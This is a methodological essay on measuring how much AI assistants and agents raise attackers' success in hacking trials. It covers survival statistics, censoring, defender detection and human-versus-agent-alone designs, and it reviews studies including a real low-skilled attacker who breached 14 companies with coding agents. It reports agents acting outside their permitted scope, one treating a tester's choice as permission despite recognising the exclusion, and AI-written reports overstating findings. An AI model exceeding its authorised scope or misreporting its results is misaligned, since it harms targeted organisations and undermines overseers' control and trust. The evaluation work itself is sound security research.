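Murray and colleagues estimate that AI helps most with three ATT&CK tactics: Initial Access, Execution (running malicious code) and Impact. They based these estimates on benchmark scores and judgement. A human trial in which some participants start partway through the attack could directly measure some of the probabilities they estimated.

### When early uplift doesn't reach the end

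Suppose an attack has three stages with pass rates of 90%, 60% and 2%. Multiplying these rates gives 108 expected successes in 10,000 attempts. If AI makes the first stage certain, the expected number rises to 120. If it instead raises the last pass rate from 2% to 4%, the number rises to 216. Murray and colleagues didn't ask for AI estimates on tactics that already succeed at least 85% of the time. Raising such a tactic to 100% would increase overall success by at most 18% in relative terms, if the other probabilities stayed the same.

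Even 120 successes may be an overestimate. People who need AI to pass an easy stage are probably the least likely to pass a hard one. If none of them pass the hard stage, the number of successes stays at 108 however many more people pass the easy one. This may be what happened on RAND's harder chains, which almost nobody finished. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating measurement on bottleneck tasks, where a little uplift could quickly increase the number of successful attacks.

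Uplift in the early stages of an attack can still cause harm when an early stage is the attacker's goal. One of Murray and colleagues' scenarios concerns initial access brokers, criminals who gain footholds and sell them to others. Early uplift could also increase the number of attacks. When an attack can't begin without preparation, Murray and colleagues sometimes treat failure to prepare as fewer attempts per attacker rather than a lower chance of success. Some of RAND's onboarding uplift may also count as an increase in attempts, if beginners who would have given up make more of them.

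## Measuring time to success

An attacker who takes an hour can pose a much greater threat than one who gets equally far in a week, because defenders have less time to notice the attack. Time to compromise is the time from the start of an attempt to a defined success, such as control of a target machine. It is simple to record for people who succeed, but difficult to handle for those who don't, who are often the majority in a hacking trial.

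### Time to compromise in security research

Early researchers borrowed from reliability engineering, which studies how long machines run before they fail. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) used data from experiments in which people attacked computer systems. In one, described in the companion article *Security intrusion process* (1997), undergraduates attacked a distributed system while the researchers continuously recorded their activity.

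Jonsson and Olovsson proposed that attackers go through three phases. Breaches are rare in the learning phase, much more common in the standard attack phase, and rare again in the innovative phase, presumably because the easier methods have run out. In the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

Here S(t) is the chance that no breach has happened by time t, and λ is the breach rate. Because λ is constant, someone who has tried for five hours is no more likely to succeed in the next hour than someone who has just started. That is plausible for attackers who already know their methods, but it probably describes novices poorly, since they may spend most of a trial in the learning phase.

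*Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) defines time to compromise as the time an attacker needs to gain a given level of privilege on a given part of a system. The model has three cases. An attacker who already has a working exploit for a known flaw needs eight hours on average. One who has to find or write an exploit needs 5.8 days per flaw tried. Otherwise, the attacker has to wait for a new flaw or discover one, which takes about 21 days for an expert and 193 for a novice.

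McQueen and colleagues acknowledged that they had little reliable data. They chose the eight hours "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because pairs of non-professional attackers in earlier experiments had needed about four hours. They also assumed that novices have 50 exploits available and experts 450. In the model, a novice attacking a machine with 20 known flaws therefore has a 10% chance of already having a suitable exploit, and an expert has a 61% chance. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* later revised the model to address mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the original.

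This model's assumptions about skill may not hold when attackers use AI. McQueen and colleagues estimated that novices could exploit only 15% of known flaws, because the rest needed code that was hard to find, understand or adapt. AI models now write such code on request. A trial can measure how much time this saves, as long as the analysis includes participants who fail.

### A worked example

Suppose ten people with AI and ten without it attack the same machine for up to eight hours. In the AI arm, eight people succeed, after 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7.5, 7.5 and 7.5 hours. In the control arm, three succeed, after 2, 5 and 7 hours. The other nine attempts are censored, meaning they ended before success, so researchers know only that these people would have needed more than eight hours.

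If AI turns failures into late successes, it raises the average time among those who succeed, even if it slows no one down. The people who succeeded took 4.94 hours on average with AI and 4.67 without it, but the AI average includes three people who finished just before the limit, and the control average leaves out seven who never finished.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study time until death, avoids this mistake by keeping everyone in the calculation. The survival function S(t) is the probability that a person has not yet succeeded by time t. The Kaplan-Meier method estimates it by multiplying together the shares of people who remain unsuccessful at each success time:

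S(t) = product of (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ) over all success times tⱼ up to t

Here dⱼ is the number who succeed at time tⱼ and nⱼ is the number still trying just before then. In the control arm, one of ten people succeeds at hour 2 and one of the remaining nine at hour 5, so S(5) = 9/10 × 8/9 = 0.8.

| Hours since the start | Not yet successful, AI arm | Not yet successful, control arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% |
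| 2 | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 70% | 90% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |
| 6 | 50% | 80% |
| 7 | 50% | 70% |
| 7.5 | 20% | 70% |
| 8 | 20% | 70% |

Half of the AI arm had succeeded by hour 6, so its median time to success was 6 hours. The control arm had no median because fewer than half of its members succeeded.

The restricted mean time summarises the whole curve in one number. It is the average time people spend trying, up to a limit τ:

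restricted mean = average of min(T, τ) = area under S(t) from 0 to τ

With a limit of eight hours, each unsuccessful person counts as eight hours. The AI arm's restricted mean is (39.5 + 2 × 8) ÷ 10, or 5.55 hours, and the control arm's is (14 + 7 × 8) ÷ 10, or 7.00 hours. AI therefore saved an average of 1.45 hours per person. In the AI arm, 20% of people were unsuccessful, compared with 70% in the control arm.

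The saving depends on the limit, and over the first four hours it is only 0.4 hours. *Statistical Issues and Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Clinical Trials* (Yin, Zhang and Jin, 2020) gives an example from a trial of the antiviral lopinavir-ritonavir. Over 14 days, treated patients improved 0.67 days sooner on average (p = 0.02). Over 28 days, they improved 1.67 days sooner, but the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09). Researchers should fix the limit before seeing the data, because otherwise they can pick one that supports the conclusion they want.

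### Testing the difference

The log-rank test compares the two curves. At each success time, it works out how many of the successes would fall in the AI arm if AI made no difference:

E = sum of dⱼ × (number still trying in the AI arm ÷ nⱼ)

z = (O − E) ÷ √V

O is the number of successes in the AI arm. V, the variance, is the sum of dⱼ × aⱼ × (1 − aⱼ) × (nⱼ − dⱼ) ÷ (nⱼ − 1), where aⱼ is the AI arm's share of the people still trying. At hour 2, nine people in the AI arm and ten in the control arm are still trying, and two of the 19 succeed. The expected number of successes in the AI arm at that hour is therefore 2 × 9/19, or 0.95. Over the whole trial, the AI arm's expected number of successes is 4.86 and the actual number is 8. With V = 2.51, z is 1.99 and p is about 0.047.

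Other methods show weaker evidence of a benefit. Fisher's exact test, which ignores time and compares eight successes with three, gives p = 0.07. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.45 hours saved runs from about −0.8 to 3.7. The restricted mean shows a weaker effect because three of the AI arm's successes came at 7.5 hours. The log-rank test counts each of them as a full success, while in the restricted mean each saves only half an hour. With only 11 successes, none of these results is strong evidence. Researchers should name their main test before the trial.

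### The hazard ratio

Medical trials usually report a hazard ratio. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which people succeed at time t, among those who haven't succeeded yet, and

hazard ratio = h(t) in the AI arm ÷ h(t) in the control arm

In a hacking trial, the event is a break-in, so a hazard ratio above 1 means that AI speeds attackers up. This differs from most medical trials, where the event is a death or a relapse and a ratio below 1 means that the treatment helps.

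If the rates are constant, researchers can estimate them by dividing successes by the total hours spent trying. The AI arm had 8 successes in 55.5 hours and the control arm 3 in 70, which gives a hazard ratio of about 3.4 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.9 to 13). The more common Cox model lets the rates rise and fall but assumes that their ratio stays the same throughout the trial. This is the proportional hazards assumption. If it holds, the control arm's curve determines the AI arm's:

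S(t) with AI = (S(t) without AI)^(hazard ratio)

The assumption will often fail in hacking trials because people's skill varies so much. Suppose half of the participants are skilled and succeed at a rate of 0.5 per hour, the other half succeed at 0.05 per hour, and AI doubles everyone's rate throughout. The hazard ratio between the arms is 2 at the start, 1.26 after two hours and 1.09 after four. It falls because skilled people finish sooner with AI, so a smaller share of the people still trying are skilled in the AI arm than in the control arm.

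A short trial would therefore give a larger hazard ratio than a long one, even with the same people and the same AI. For this reason, Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, argue that the hazard ratio can't serve as a general measure of treatment effects and recommend considering restricted means instead. In the example, the restricted means over an eight-hour trial are 3.3 hours with AI and 4.3 hours without it. A restricted mean also depends on the trial's length, but that time limit is part of its definition.

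### What timing adds to a small trial

Timing can't rescue a trial in which nearly everyone fails. With equal arms and proportional hazards, the log-rank test has an 80% chance of detecting a given hazard ratio if

total successes needed ≈ 31.4 ÷ (ln hazard ratio)²

Detecting a hazard ratio of 2 requires about 65 successes across both arms, however many people take part. If 20% of the control arm succeeds within the time limit, a ratio of 2 implies that 36% of the AI arm does, and the trial needs about 230 participants. Comparing the two success rates would require about 240, so measuring time to success barely reduces the number of participants needed here.

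Recording times is much more useful when the target is easy. If 80% of the control arm succeeds, a hazard ratio of 2 implies 96% success in the AI arm. A trial that records times then needs about 75 participants, compared with about 120 for one that records only success or failure. Timing therefore helps most against ceiling effects, which will become more common as agents improve. On RAND's harder chains, nearly every attempt ended without success, so there would have been almost no success times for a log-rank test to compare.

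A trial can score what its testers find instead of measuring time, as *Beyond Automation* did. Its researchers recorded every attack machine's screen, so they could probably still work out when each tester first reached the internal network.

### RAND's speed figures

Aguirre and colleagues report that novices who completed a challenge in the RAND trial did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it. For technical participants, the ratio was 1.4. Neither difference was statistically significant.

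Both figures compare only people who finished, as the misleading averages in the worked example did. Those averages made AI look slower than it was, but the same bias can also make it look faster. Suppose two people in the control arm finish after 2 and 7 hours, an average of 4.5. In the AI arm, the first person's counterpart also takes 2 hours, but AI confuses the second's so badly that they never finish. The AI arm's average is then 2 hours, which makes AI look 2.25 times as fast even though it sped no one up.

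That is an unlikely account of RAND's result for novices, because more of them finished the easiest chain with AI than without it. A faster average among a larger group of finishers suggests that AI saved time. But "2.2 times as fast" overstates how much AI helped the typical novice. Suppose 20% of novices finish without AI, in 5.5 hours on average, and 38% finish with it, in 2.5 hours. The finishers are 2.2 times as fast, but the restricted means over eight hours are 7.5 hours without AI and 5.9 with it, a ratio of about 1.3, because most novices in both arms don't finish and are counted at the full eight hours.

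The gap between 2.2 and 1.4 is even weaker evidence that AI sped up novices more than technical participants. AI's estimated effect on completing the easiest chain was also larger for novices, so AI probably had a larger effect on which novices finished than on which technical participants did. This makes the novices who finished with AI less comparable to those who finished without it.

### Meta's curves by phase

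Wan and colleagues used survival methods in the Meta study, and its non-significant results for novices and experts came from log-rank tests. They plotted the share of people who had not yet completed each of the four phases against time spent in that phase. The largest gap was among novices in the second phase, identifying a vulnerability, but it wasn't statistically significant either.

Participants timed themselves. To correct errors, the study lead read everyone's terminal history and applied stricter rules. For example, participants could count the second phase as complete once they had an idea of what to attack, but the study lead counted it only if the history showed that they had found the right password or flaw. Logging milestones automatically would avoid both the self-timing and the manual review.

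Among people who completed the same phase in both hours, novices were on average 9 minutes and 12 seconds faster with the model and experts were 1 minute and 44 seconds faster. This has an advantage over RAND's figures because it compares each person's times with and without the model. But it leaves out novices who completed a phase only with the model, who may have benefited most from it. Because everyone used the model second, practice may explain some of the time saved.

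Each phase's clock started when the previous phase ended, which creates two further problems. The later curves include only people who passed the earlier phases, so they have the same selection problem as stage-by-stage pass rates. People who are slow in one phase also have less of the hour left for the next. Suppose ten fast people finish phase 1 after 10 minutes and need 20 more for phase 2. Ten slow people finish phase 1 after 45 minutes and need 40 more, but have only 15 left. At minute 20 of phase 2, only the fast people are still under observation, and all of them finish. The Kaplan-Meier curve falls to zero, as if everyone could complete phase 2 within 20 minutes, although half of the participants need 40.

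Researchers can avoid both problems by timing every milestone from the start of the session and including everyone, whether or not they passed the earlier stages. The curve for stage 2 then shows how soon people get that far, which is usually what a defender wants to know. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* plotted time to completion for each of its laboratory tasks over the whole study. To time stage 2 alone, researchers would need to give people who start it late the full time allowance for that stage.

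### Several attempts by one person

Survival tests normally treat every observation as coming from a different person. In Meta's study, each participant appears in both curves and can contribute several phases to each. Ignoring these repeats can make the result look more certain than it is, because four phases by one person contain less information than one phase each by four people. But it can also lose the precision gained by comparing people with themselves.

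The protocol for *Helpful or Harmful?*, the crossover experiment on repairing code, handles this with a frailty term. Each participant gets a personal multiplier uᵢ for how fast they work in general:

hazard for person i = uᵢ × h₀(t) × e^(b × AI)

Here h₀(t) is the rate for an average person without AI, AI is 1 for people with AI and 0 for people without it, and e^b is the hazard ratio. The model jointly estimates the effect of AI and how much the multipliers vary between people. It also deals with the shrinking hazard ratio described above, because e^b is the effect on one person's rate rather than on the rate of a changing group.

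In a pilot with eight doctoral students and a limit of 20 minutes per task, the mean time was 13.8 minutes with AI and 15.6 without it. Participants said 20 minutes was often too short without AI, so the researchers extended the limit to 30 for the main study. The clock in this protocol stops when someone submits code that runs, even if the repair is wrong. In both conditions, only about half of the pilot's submissions passed the tests, so the times measure how soon people thought they had finished or settled for what they had. A hacking trial avoids this problem if it stops the clock only when a participant submits a correct flag.

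### Giving up and waiting

The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that censoring is unrelated to a person's chances of success. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that patients who leave a study must be as likely to experience the event later as those who remain. Censoring due to a power cut meets this condition, as does censoring at the end of an eight-hour session if everyone starts together. Censoring participants when they give up does not, because people usually give up when they are stuck.

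In the worked example, suppose four of the seven unsuccessful people in the control arm went home after four hours. If researchers treat these four as censored at that point, the estimated share without success at eight hours falls from 70% to 54%, and the estimated uplift falls from 50 percentage points to 34. The estimates change even though no additional person succeeded, because censoring relies on the assumption that the four who left would have succeeded as often as the people who stayed.

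For most purposes, researchers should count someone who gives up as unsuccessful for the full eight hours. AI may change how long people persist, so giving up is part of what the trial measures. Censoring people when they give up would hide that effect. Aguirre and colleagues advise company security teams to prepare for attackers who persist longer because of AI.

Waiting for a model to respond also takes time, and one participant in Meta's study said it slowed their work. One long answer took 37 seconds, and 30 answers that slow would take more than 18 minutes of the hour. Researchers should include this time in the main result, because real attackers have to wait too. They should also record it separately, since a faster server could remove most of the delay without any improvement in the model. An outage interrupted one session of Meta's study between the two hours, and seven experts had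 to do the second part on another day. If a service fails during an attempt, it is reasonable to stop the clock, unlike for ordinary waiting, as long as the rule is in the study plan and applies to both arms.

When people use AI agents, elapsed time and human effort can differ greatly. A person who starts an agent, leaves for six hours and returns to a finished attack has a time to compromise of six hours but may have worked for only ten minutes. Elapsed time matters to a defender trying to stop the attack, while human effort helps determine how many attacks one person can run at once.

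### When a defender ends the attempt

In a trial with live defenders, an attacker may be caught and removed before succeeding. Statisticians call this removal a competing event because it prevents success, the event being measured. *Intrusion process modeling for security quantification* models an attack as a series of phases that each take time and that detection can interrupt.

Treating detected attackers as censored at the moment of detection can produce uplift that doesn't exist. Suppose each arm has ten attackers, and using AI makes them easier to detect. In the control arm, defenders remove four attackers after two hours, and three of the remaining six succeed after four hours. In the AI arm, defenders remove six attackers after two hours, and three of the remaining four succeed after four hours.

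| | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by defenders at hour 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Succeeded at hour 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Success rate if detected people count as censored | 50% | 75% |
| Actual success rate | 30% | 30% |

The same number of attackers succeeded in each arm, but the censored analysis gives an uplift of 25 percentage points. It estimates how many attackers would succeed if none were detected, and this estimate is right only if the detected attackers would otherwise have done as well as the others.

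The correct measure is the cumulative incidence, the probability of succeeding by time t before being detected:

cumulative incidence = sum of (share neither successful nor detected just before tⱼ) × dⱼ/nⱼ

This is 0.6 × 3/6 for the control arm and 0.4 × 3/4 for the AI arm, both of which equal 30%. When every session has the same time limit, researchers can get the same answer by counting detected people as unsuccessful until the end of the session.

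The original analysis of the lopinavir-ritonavir trial did this for patients who died, since they could no longer recover. Yin and colleagues object that the method hides when the deaths happened. The same objection applies to a hacking trial, because a defender who removes an intruder after ten minutes prevents more damage than one who takes seven hours. Researchers should therefore plot a second curve for each arm, showing the share of attackers detected over time.

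## When the participant directs an autonomous agent

A participant directing an agent doesn't type the commands, as a chatbot user would. They set the goal, approve or forbid actions, supply facts the agent lacks and correct its errors, or leave it alone for hours. Agent and chatbot assistance are therefore different experimental treatments, even with the same model. A chatbot user's attack stops when the user stops, but an agent may continue and succeed alone, so researchers also need to know how much the participant contributed.

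In the survey for *Beyond Automation*, 60 of the 159 language model users mostly gave the model a goal, a scope and some constraints, then let it plan and carry out the steps, though 46 of the 60 still had to intervene at times. Their most common complaint, from 43%, was that the model went beyond the permitted scope or took unsafe actions. Only one of the 18 people who mainly asked for help with single steps reported this.

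### Three conditions

A trial with two arms shows how much people gain from an agent, but not whether the agent needed them. To find out, researchers have to test three conditions on the same targets: the person alone, the agent alone, and the person with the agent. Besides the uplift, they can then calculate a second difference:

person's contribution = success rate of people with the agent − success rate of the agent alone

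The table gives invented results for a trial with novices and professionals.

| | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 5% | 40% |
| Agent alone | 60% | 60% |
| Person with agent | 55% | 80% |
| Uplift | 50 points | 40 points |
| Person's contribution | −5 points | 20 points |

The novices gain more from the agent than the professionals do, but the agent does slightly better alone than with a novice directing it. If a trial had no agent-alone condition, readers would see only the uplift and might conclude that novices had become good at directing agents.

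Most research on people working with AI doesn't test the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. Only 171 of the comparisons also included the AI working alone. In those, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone. These averages suggest that a participant could realistically make an agent's results worse, but the experiments vary too widely for the averages to predict the result of a hacking trial.

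*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) ran all the conditions on programming tasks. Its 45 participants, all regular users of coding agents, passed 18.89% of tasks alone and 31.11% with an agent. The same model alone passed 0.67%. In a fourth condition, a researcher fixed procedural failures but gave no help with the problem itself, and the model passed 2.89%. The participants therefore added about 28 percentage points more than someone who only kept the software running. This difference is so large partly because the study included only tasks that the leading models of the time almost always failed.

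In the agent-alone condition, someone still has to write the first instruction, and a good one may contain much of what an expert knows. Researchers could rerun the agent from each participant's opening instruction, with no further help. They could then compare these runs with runs from a standard instruction to measure the effect of the opening instruction, and with the participants' own results to measure the effect of the later help.

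A participant's hacking skill may be a limited guide to how much they add to an agent's performance. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people's scores rose by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, and they improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone. People's ability to work with AI correlated only moderately with their ability to solve problems alone, so their rankings changed when they had AI.

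### What has to stay the same

The person's contribution is only meaningful if the agent, including both the model and the program that lets it run commands, is the same with and without the person. In the university contest that Tang and colleagues studied, one agent program scored 4,900 of 7,700 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1,100 with the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5. With the stronger models, programs that let the model use a terminal freely did much better than those that limited it to a fixed set of tools. *Beyond Automation* had everyone in its AI arm use version 2.1.278 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and no other AI assistant.

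Budgets are harder to equalise. A person can restart a failed agent many times, while researchers may run the agent alone only once. If the person succeeds on the fifth try, some of their apparent contribution comes from the four extra attempts. Participants can also use very different numbers of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *Beyond Automation*, the range was 44 million to 1.5 billion. Two testers who each used about 500 million tokens scored 12 and 135, so token use alone doesn't explain the results. A trial should still either cap token use or report success at several levels of it.

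An agent working alone needs automatic approval to run commands, while an agent directed by a participant usually has to ask before each one and waits whenever the participant is away. A comparison between the two would then measure the effect of these delays as well as the participant's judgement. Researchers could instead give the agent automatic approval in both conditions and let participants interrupt it.

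Training affects whom the results describe. The players in Tang's contest watched a two-minute video about their chat assistant. A full day of practice would probably have improved their results, but the trial would then measure what trained users can do. If researchers also install the agent for everyone, they remove an obstacle that a real novice would face. Suppose 60% of novices can get an agent running on their own and 95% of those then succeed. Then 57% of everyone offered the agent would succeed, but a trial with the agent already installed would measure a 95% success rate.

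### RAND's retest

In RAND's June 2026 retest of the challenges from its chatbot trial, Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The retest was close to an agent-alone condition, since the researchers put no meaningful security knowledge into their prompts and stepped in only when a process stalled. The models solved every challenge in under an hour for less than $20 in total.

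Nobody was randomly assigned to use the agent, but the result is still informative because almost no one in the original trial had completed the two harder attack chains, even with a chatbot and eight hours. If the agent were no better than those participants and had a 2% chance of completing a chain on each attempt, it would complete both chains less than 1% of the time, even with five independent attempts at each. Differences in the skill of the people involved are also unlikely to explain the result, since the original participants included technical people with some background in cybersecurity.

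Random assignment matters most when an effect is small enough that differences between the groups could explain it. Here, results went from near-certain failure to success on every challenge, so the retest is strong evidence that the 2026 agents could solve challenges that people using the 2025 chatbots could not.

Sperisen and colleagues go further and conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. The retest didn't measure this, because its users were researchers rather than novices. Researchers can leave security knowledge out of their prompts, but they still know that every challenge has a solution and can probably tell a stalled process from a slow one. A novice might stop an agent that was making progress, or believe a false report of success.

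The other evidence on novices is mixed. The beginner studied by Schachner and Wachter failed one challenge after ten hours with an agent, though the agent ran on older models. Players in Tang's contest had the same models as the agents, but through a chat assistant, and most teams scored lower than the best agents alone. Tang and colleagues attribute much of this to the players' prompts. Some of the weakest teams kept resubmitting the whole challenge without adding any information. This worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% across all tasks by people with little AI experience.

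A direct test would be to give randomly chosen novices a subscription to an agent, start timing before they install it and provide no help. Even a small trial could be useful. If 18 of 20 novices solved a chain that almost nobody had solved before, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate would be about 70% to 97%.

### Forty testers on one network

*Beyond Automation* comes closer to the full design than any other hacking study. It randomly assigned one tester in each of 20 matched pairs to use the agent and the other to work without any language model. In each arm, 13 testers had sustained or extensive experience and only one in the lowest category, so the results are about experienced testers.

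At the start of their eight hours, testers knew only the target's entry address and which parts of the network they were allowed to test. The network had an outward-facing section and three internal ones, which testers could reach only through the outward-facing section. The researchers also ran the same agent once without a tester.

| | With agent (20 people) | Without AI (20 people) | Agent alone (one run) |
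|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached an internal machine | 13 (65%) | 3 (15%) | No |
| Acted outside the permitted scope | 15 (75%) | 2 (10%) | Yes |
| Actions outside the scope | 505 | 8 | 73 |

The tester with the agent had the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials. The difference in how often testers reached internal machines was 50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20 to 70 if the pairing is ignored. This is the strongest evidence of uplift from any controlled hacking study so far.

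The scores depend on judgement, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. Findings earned the same severity points as in the study by Lin and colleagues, from 8 for a critical finding down to 1 for information without a demonstrated effect. The two experts agreed about 90% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.86), and a third helped settle the disagreements. High and critical findings alone gave the AI arm 54 points per person and the control arm 24, so the gap doesn't come from trivial reports.

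The researchers checked whether each claim was valid before rating it. They rejected 26% of the AI arm's 411 candidate findings and 19% of the control arm's 139. Some reports written with AI overstated what the tester had achieved, and one attributed a result to the wrong machine. The screening made little difference to the comparison. The AI arm had 3.0 times as many candidate findings as the control arm and 2.7 times as many accepted ones.

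The highest score, 158, came from a participant working without AI. That person earned 30% of the control arm's points, and excluding them would lower the arm's mean to about 20. Control participants also made 16 findings that nobody in the AI arm made, including ten of high severity and one critical, so the agent did not simply add to what people would have found without it.

The agents tended to attack in the same way. Of the 13 people who got into the internal network with an agent, 12 entered through the same web application. At least two of the three people who succeeded without AI used a different route, through a network gateway. The uplift is therefore sensitive to the choice of target. If that web application had been secure and the 12 had found no other way in, only one person in the AI arm would have succeeded, and the measured uplift could have been negative. Researchers need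 several different networks to address this problem, because adding participants on the same network wouldn't solve it.

Four people accounted for 87% of the AI arm's out-of-scope actions, but the problem was widespread even without them. In one case, the agent proposed testing an out-of-scope network and the tester selected that option. The agent then treated the choice as permission, even after it recognised that the original instructions excluded the network. A criminal has no permitted scope, so in a study of attackers these actions mainly indicate how loosely people controlled their agents.

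### What the testers added

The testers slightly lowered the agent's score. Their mean was 10 points below what the agent scored alone, and at least half of them scored less than it did. But they were much better at getting into the internal network, which 13 of 20 managed and the agent alone did not.

The two measures differ because the score rewards many separate findings, even if none leads further into the network. The agent working alone kept exploring one vulnerable website and collected 22 findings. A tester whose agent had stalled on the same site told it to return to another application, and from there the agent made progress into the internal network.

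The researchers identified 1,131 interventions by the 20 testers and sorted them by purpose. Some had more than one purpose, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Purpose of the intervention | Share of all interventions | How often the agent then changed or widened its line of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target, method or next step | 48% | 45% |
| Restricting or stopping the agent | 21% | 46% |
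| Supplying information | 17% | 26% |
| Approving a proposal | 17% | 16% |
| Asking for information or a check | 13% | 18% |
| Correcting an error | 4% | 20% |

Testers spent much more effort on directing the agent than on correcting mistakes. Not every change of direction after an intervention was due to that intervention, because an agent may also change course by itself. Testers intervened between 8 and 182 times each, and the number of interventions correlated with the score at 0.70. This could mean that active direction helps, but testers who got further also had more decisions to make.

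Some useful interventions required little expertise. When one agent reported that it had run out of options, its tester told it to keep looking, and it later reached internal machines. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped. If agents prompted by a script that sent "keep looking" did as well as those directed by testers, the testers' main contribution would have been persistence, which a novice could also supply.

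The biggest weakness of the comparison is that the agent was run only once without a tester. If the agent alone had the same 65% chance of getting into the internal network as the people using it, a single run would still fail 35% of the time. Four failed runs would have made the difference from the testers' 13 of 20 statistically significant. Model fees in the AI arm were only about 5% of participants' pay, or roughly $7.50 per participant, so 20 runs would have cost about $150. The study supports a large uplift from giving testers an agent, but it provides only weak evidence that the agent needed the testers.

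The choice of model also matters. The researchers picked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash partly because it rarely refused authorised work. A stronger model might have entered the internal network on its own, which would have reduced the testers' contribution even though their skill was the same.

### Levels of autonomy in a contest

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of dividing the work between people and AI in an international student contest. In "human-in-the-loop" teams, people talked to a model and ran the tools themselves. In autonomous teams, people could start, stop and watch an agent but not help it solve the challenge. Hybrid teams combined the two. To earn credit for a flag, teams had to submit conversation or agent logs showing how they had obtained it, which let the organisers check what the people and the AI had each done.

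In 2025, the teams had ten days to solve 16 challenges. The 17 human-in-the-loop teams solved an average of 2.7, the two autonomous teams 5.5 and the three hybrid teams 7.7. The autonomous teams solved none of the three reverse-engineering challenges, while the hybrid teams solved 44% of them on average.

Taken at face value, the people in hybrid teams contributed 2.2 solved challenges. But the comparison includes only three hybrid teams and two autonomous ones, and one hybrid team solved only five challenges, fewer than the better autonomous team. Even if every hybrid team had beaten both autonomous teams, chance alone would produce that ranking one time in ten.

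Teams also chose their own approach, and those able to build an agent probably had more technical skill to begin with. The averages exclude another 16 teams that took part but submitted no valid solution. If some of these had built agents that never worked, the figures for agents are too high. The marking scheme also gave more weight to creativity than to the number of challenges solved, so some teams may not have tried to solve as many as they could. The definitions and the rules on evidence would transfer well to a randomised trial, but the averages are weak evidence of the effect of autonomy.

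### Fourteen companies

Evidence from a real attacker partly fills the gap that RAND's retest left. *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm OALABS examined more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server the attacker had broken into. He had copied Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, onto the server, and its owner saved the logs.

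The attacker usually gave vague instructions. The agents looked for exposed services, identified possible weaknesses, wrote the attack code and collected data. The logs recorded break-ins at at least 14 companies. The attacker's mistakes, such as asking an agent to help edit a CV containing his full name, suggest that he had little experience. But he was probably not a complete beginner, because he knew enough to run agents copied from other people's computers.

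The case shows that at least one person with limited skill could use agents to break into real companies. It doesn't show how much the agents improved his chances, because nobody knows what he would have managed without them. His success rate also can't be calculated from the fourteen victims without knowing how many companies he tried to attack. Investigators learned of the case because he carelessly left complete logs on someone else's server. More careful attackers are less likely to do that, so cases like this one may make the typical attacker who uses agents look less skilled than they are.

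The logs contain no evidence that he made any money. The agents suggested ways to profit from the data, but Help Net Security reports no evidence that he succeeded at any of them. Breaking in may have become easier for him than making money from the access, a step most hacking trials don't test.

Among the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious activity, users' level of risk did not correlate with whether they used Claude Code, a chat window or a direct connection to the model. These users chose their own tools, so the lack of correlation isn't evidence that agents give attackers no advantage.

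### When the agent succeeds alone

If an agent solves a target every time and people neither help nor hinder it, the uplift equals the share of people who fail without AI. If 5% of novices and 60% of professionals succeed without AI, novices gain 95 percentage points and professionals gain 40. Novices gain more only because they start from a lower success rate.

Such a trial still measures something important, because a rise from 5% to 100% among novices would greatly change what they can achieve. But researchers could learn almost as much by testing people without AI and running the agent separately, at a fraction of the cost of an AI arm. They would need to give participants agents mainly to learn how many people can set one up and whether their involvement makes the agent perform worse.

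Researchers who want to study human skill can choose targets that agents fail to solve alone. The UK AI Security Institute's hardest range would no longer qualify, since two models have solved it without human help. As Luo and colleagues point out, whether a task needs a person depends on the model, so a set of such targets may soon be out of date. Researchers should run the latest agent alone shortly before the trial and replace any target it solves.

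Studies can also change what they measure. If directing an attack takes half an hour of a person's attention, one person could direct 16 in an eight-hour day. A trial that gives each participant a single target would record at most one success. A trial with many targets could measure how many each person compromises per day, which is closer to the number of attempts per attacker needed for risk models. Differences in human skill could still affect the result even if the agents carried out every attack, because participants would have to decide which targets to pursue, when to give up on one and which of the agents' reports to believe.

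## Comparing AI-assisted novices with professionals

If a novice with an agent can do what used to require a professional, far more people can carry out difficult attacks. A trial with only novices can't show whether they reach professional level. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 45%. The uplift is 40 percentage points whether professionals succeed 50% of the time or 95%, but the novices with AI are close to professional level only in the first case.

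Researchers need three groups working on the same target: novices with AI, novices without it and professionals without it. They can randomly assign novices to the first two groups, but they can't randomly assign expertise, so the professionals will differ from the novices in age, confidence and patience as well as skill. These differences matter less here than they would in a study of what expertise contributes, because professionals outside the trial differ from novices in the same ways. The bigger risk is that the professionals in the trial perform worse or better than professionals normally do.

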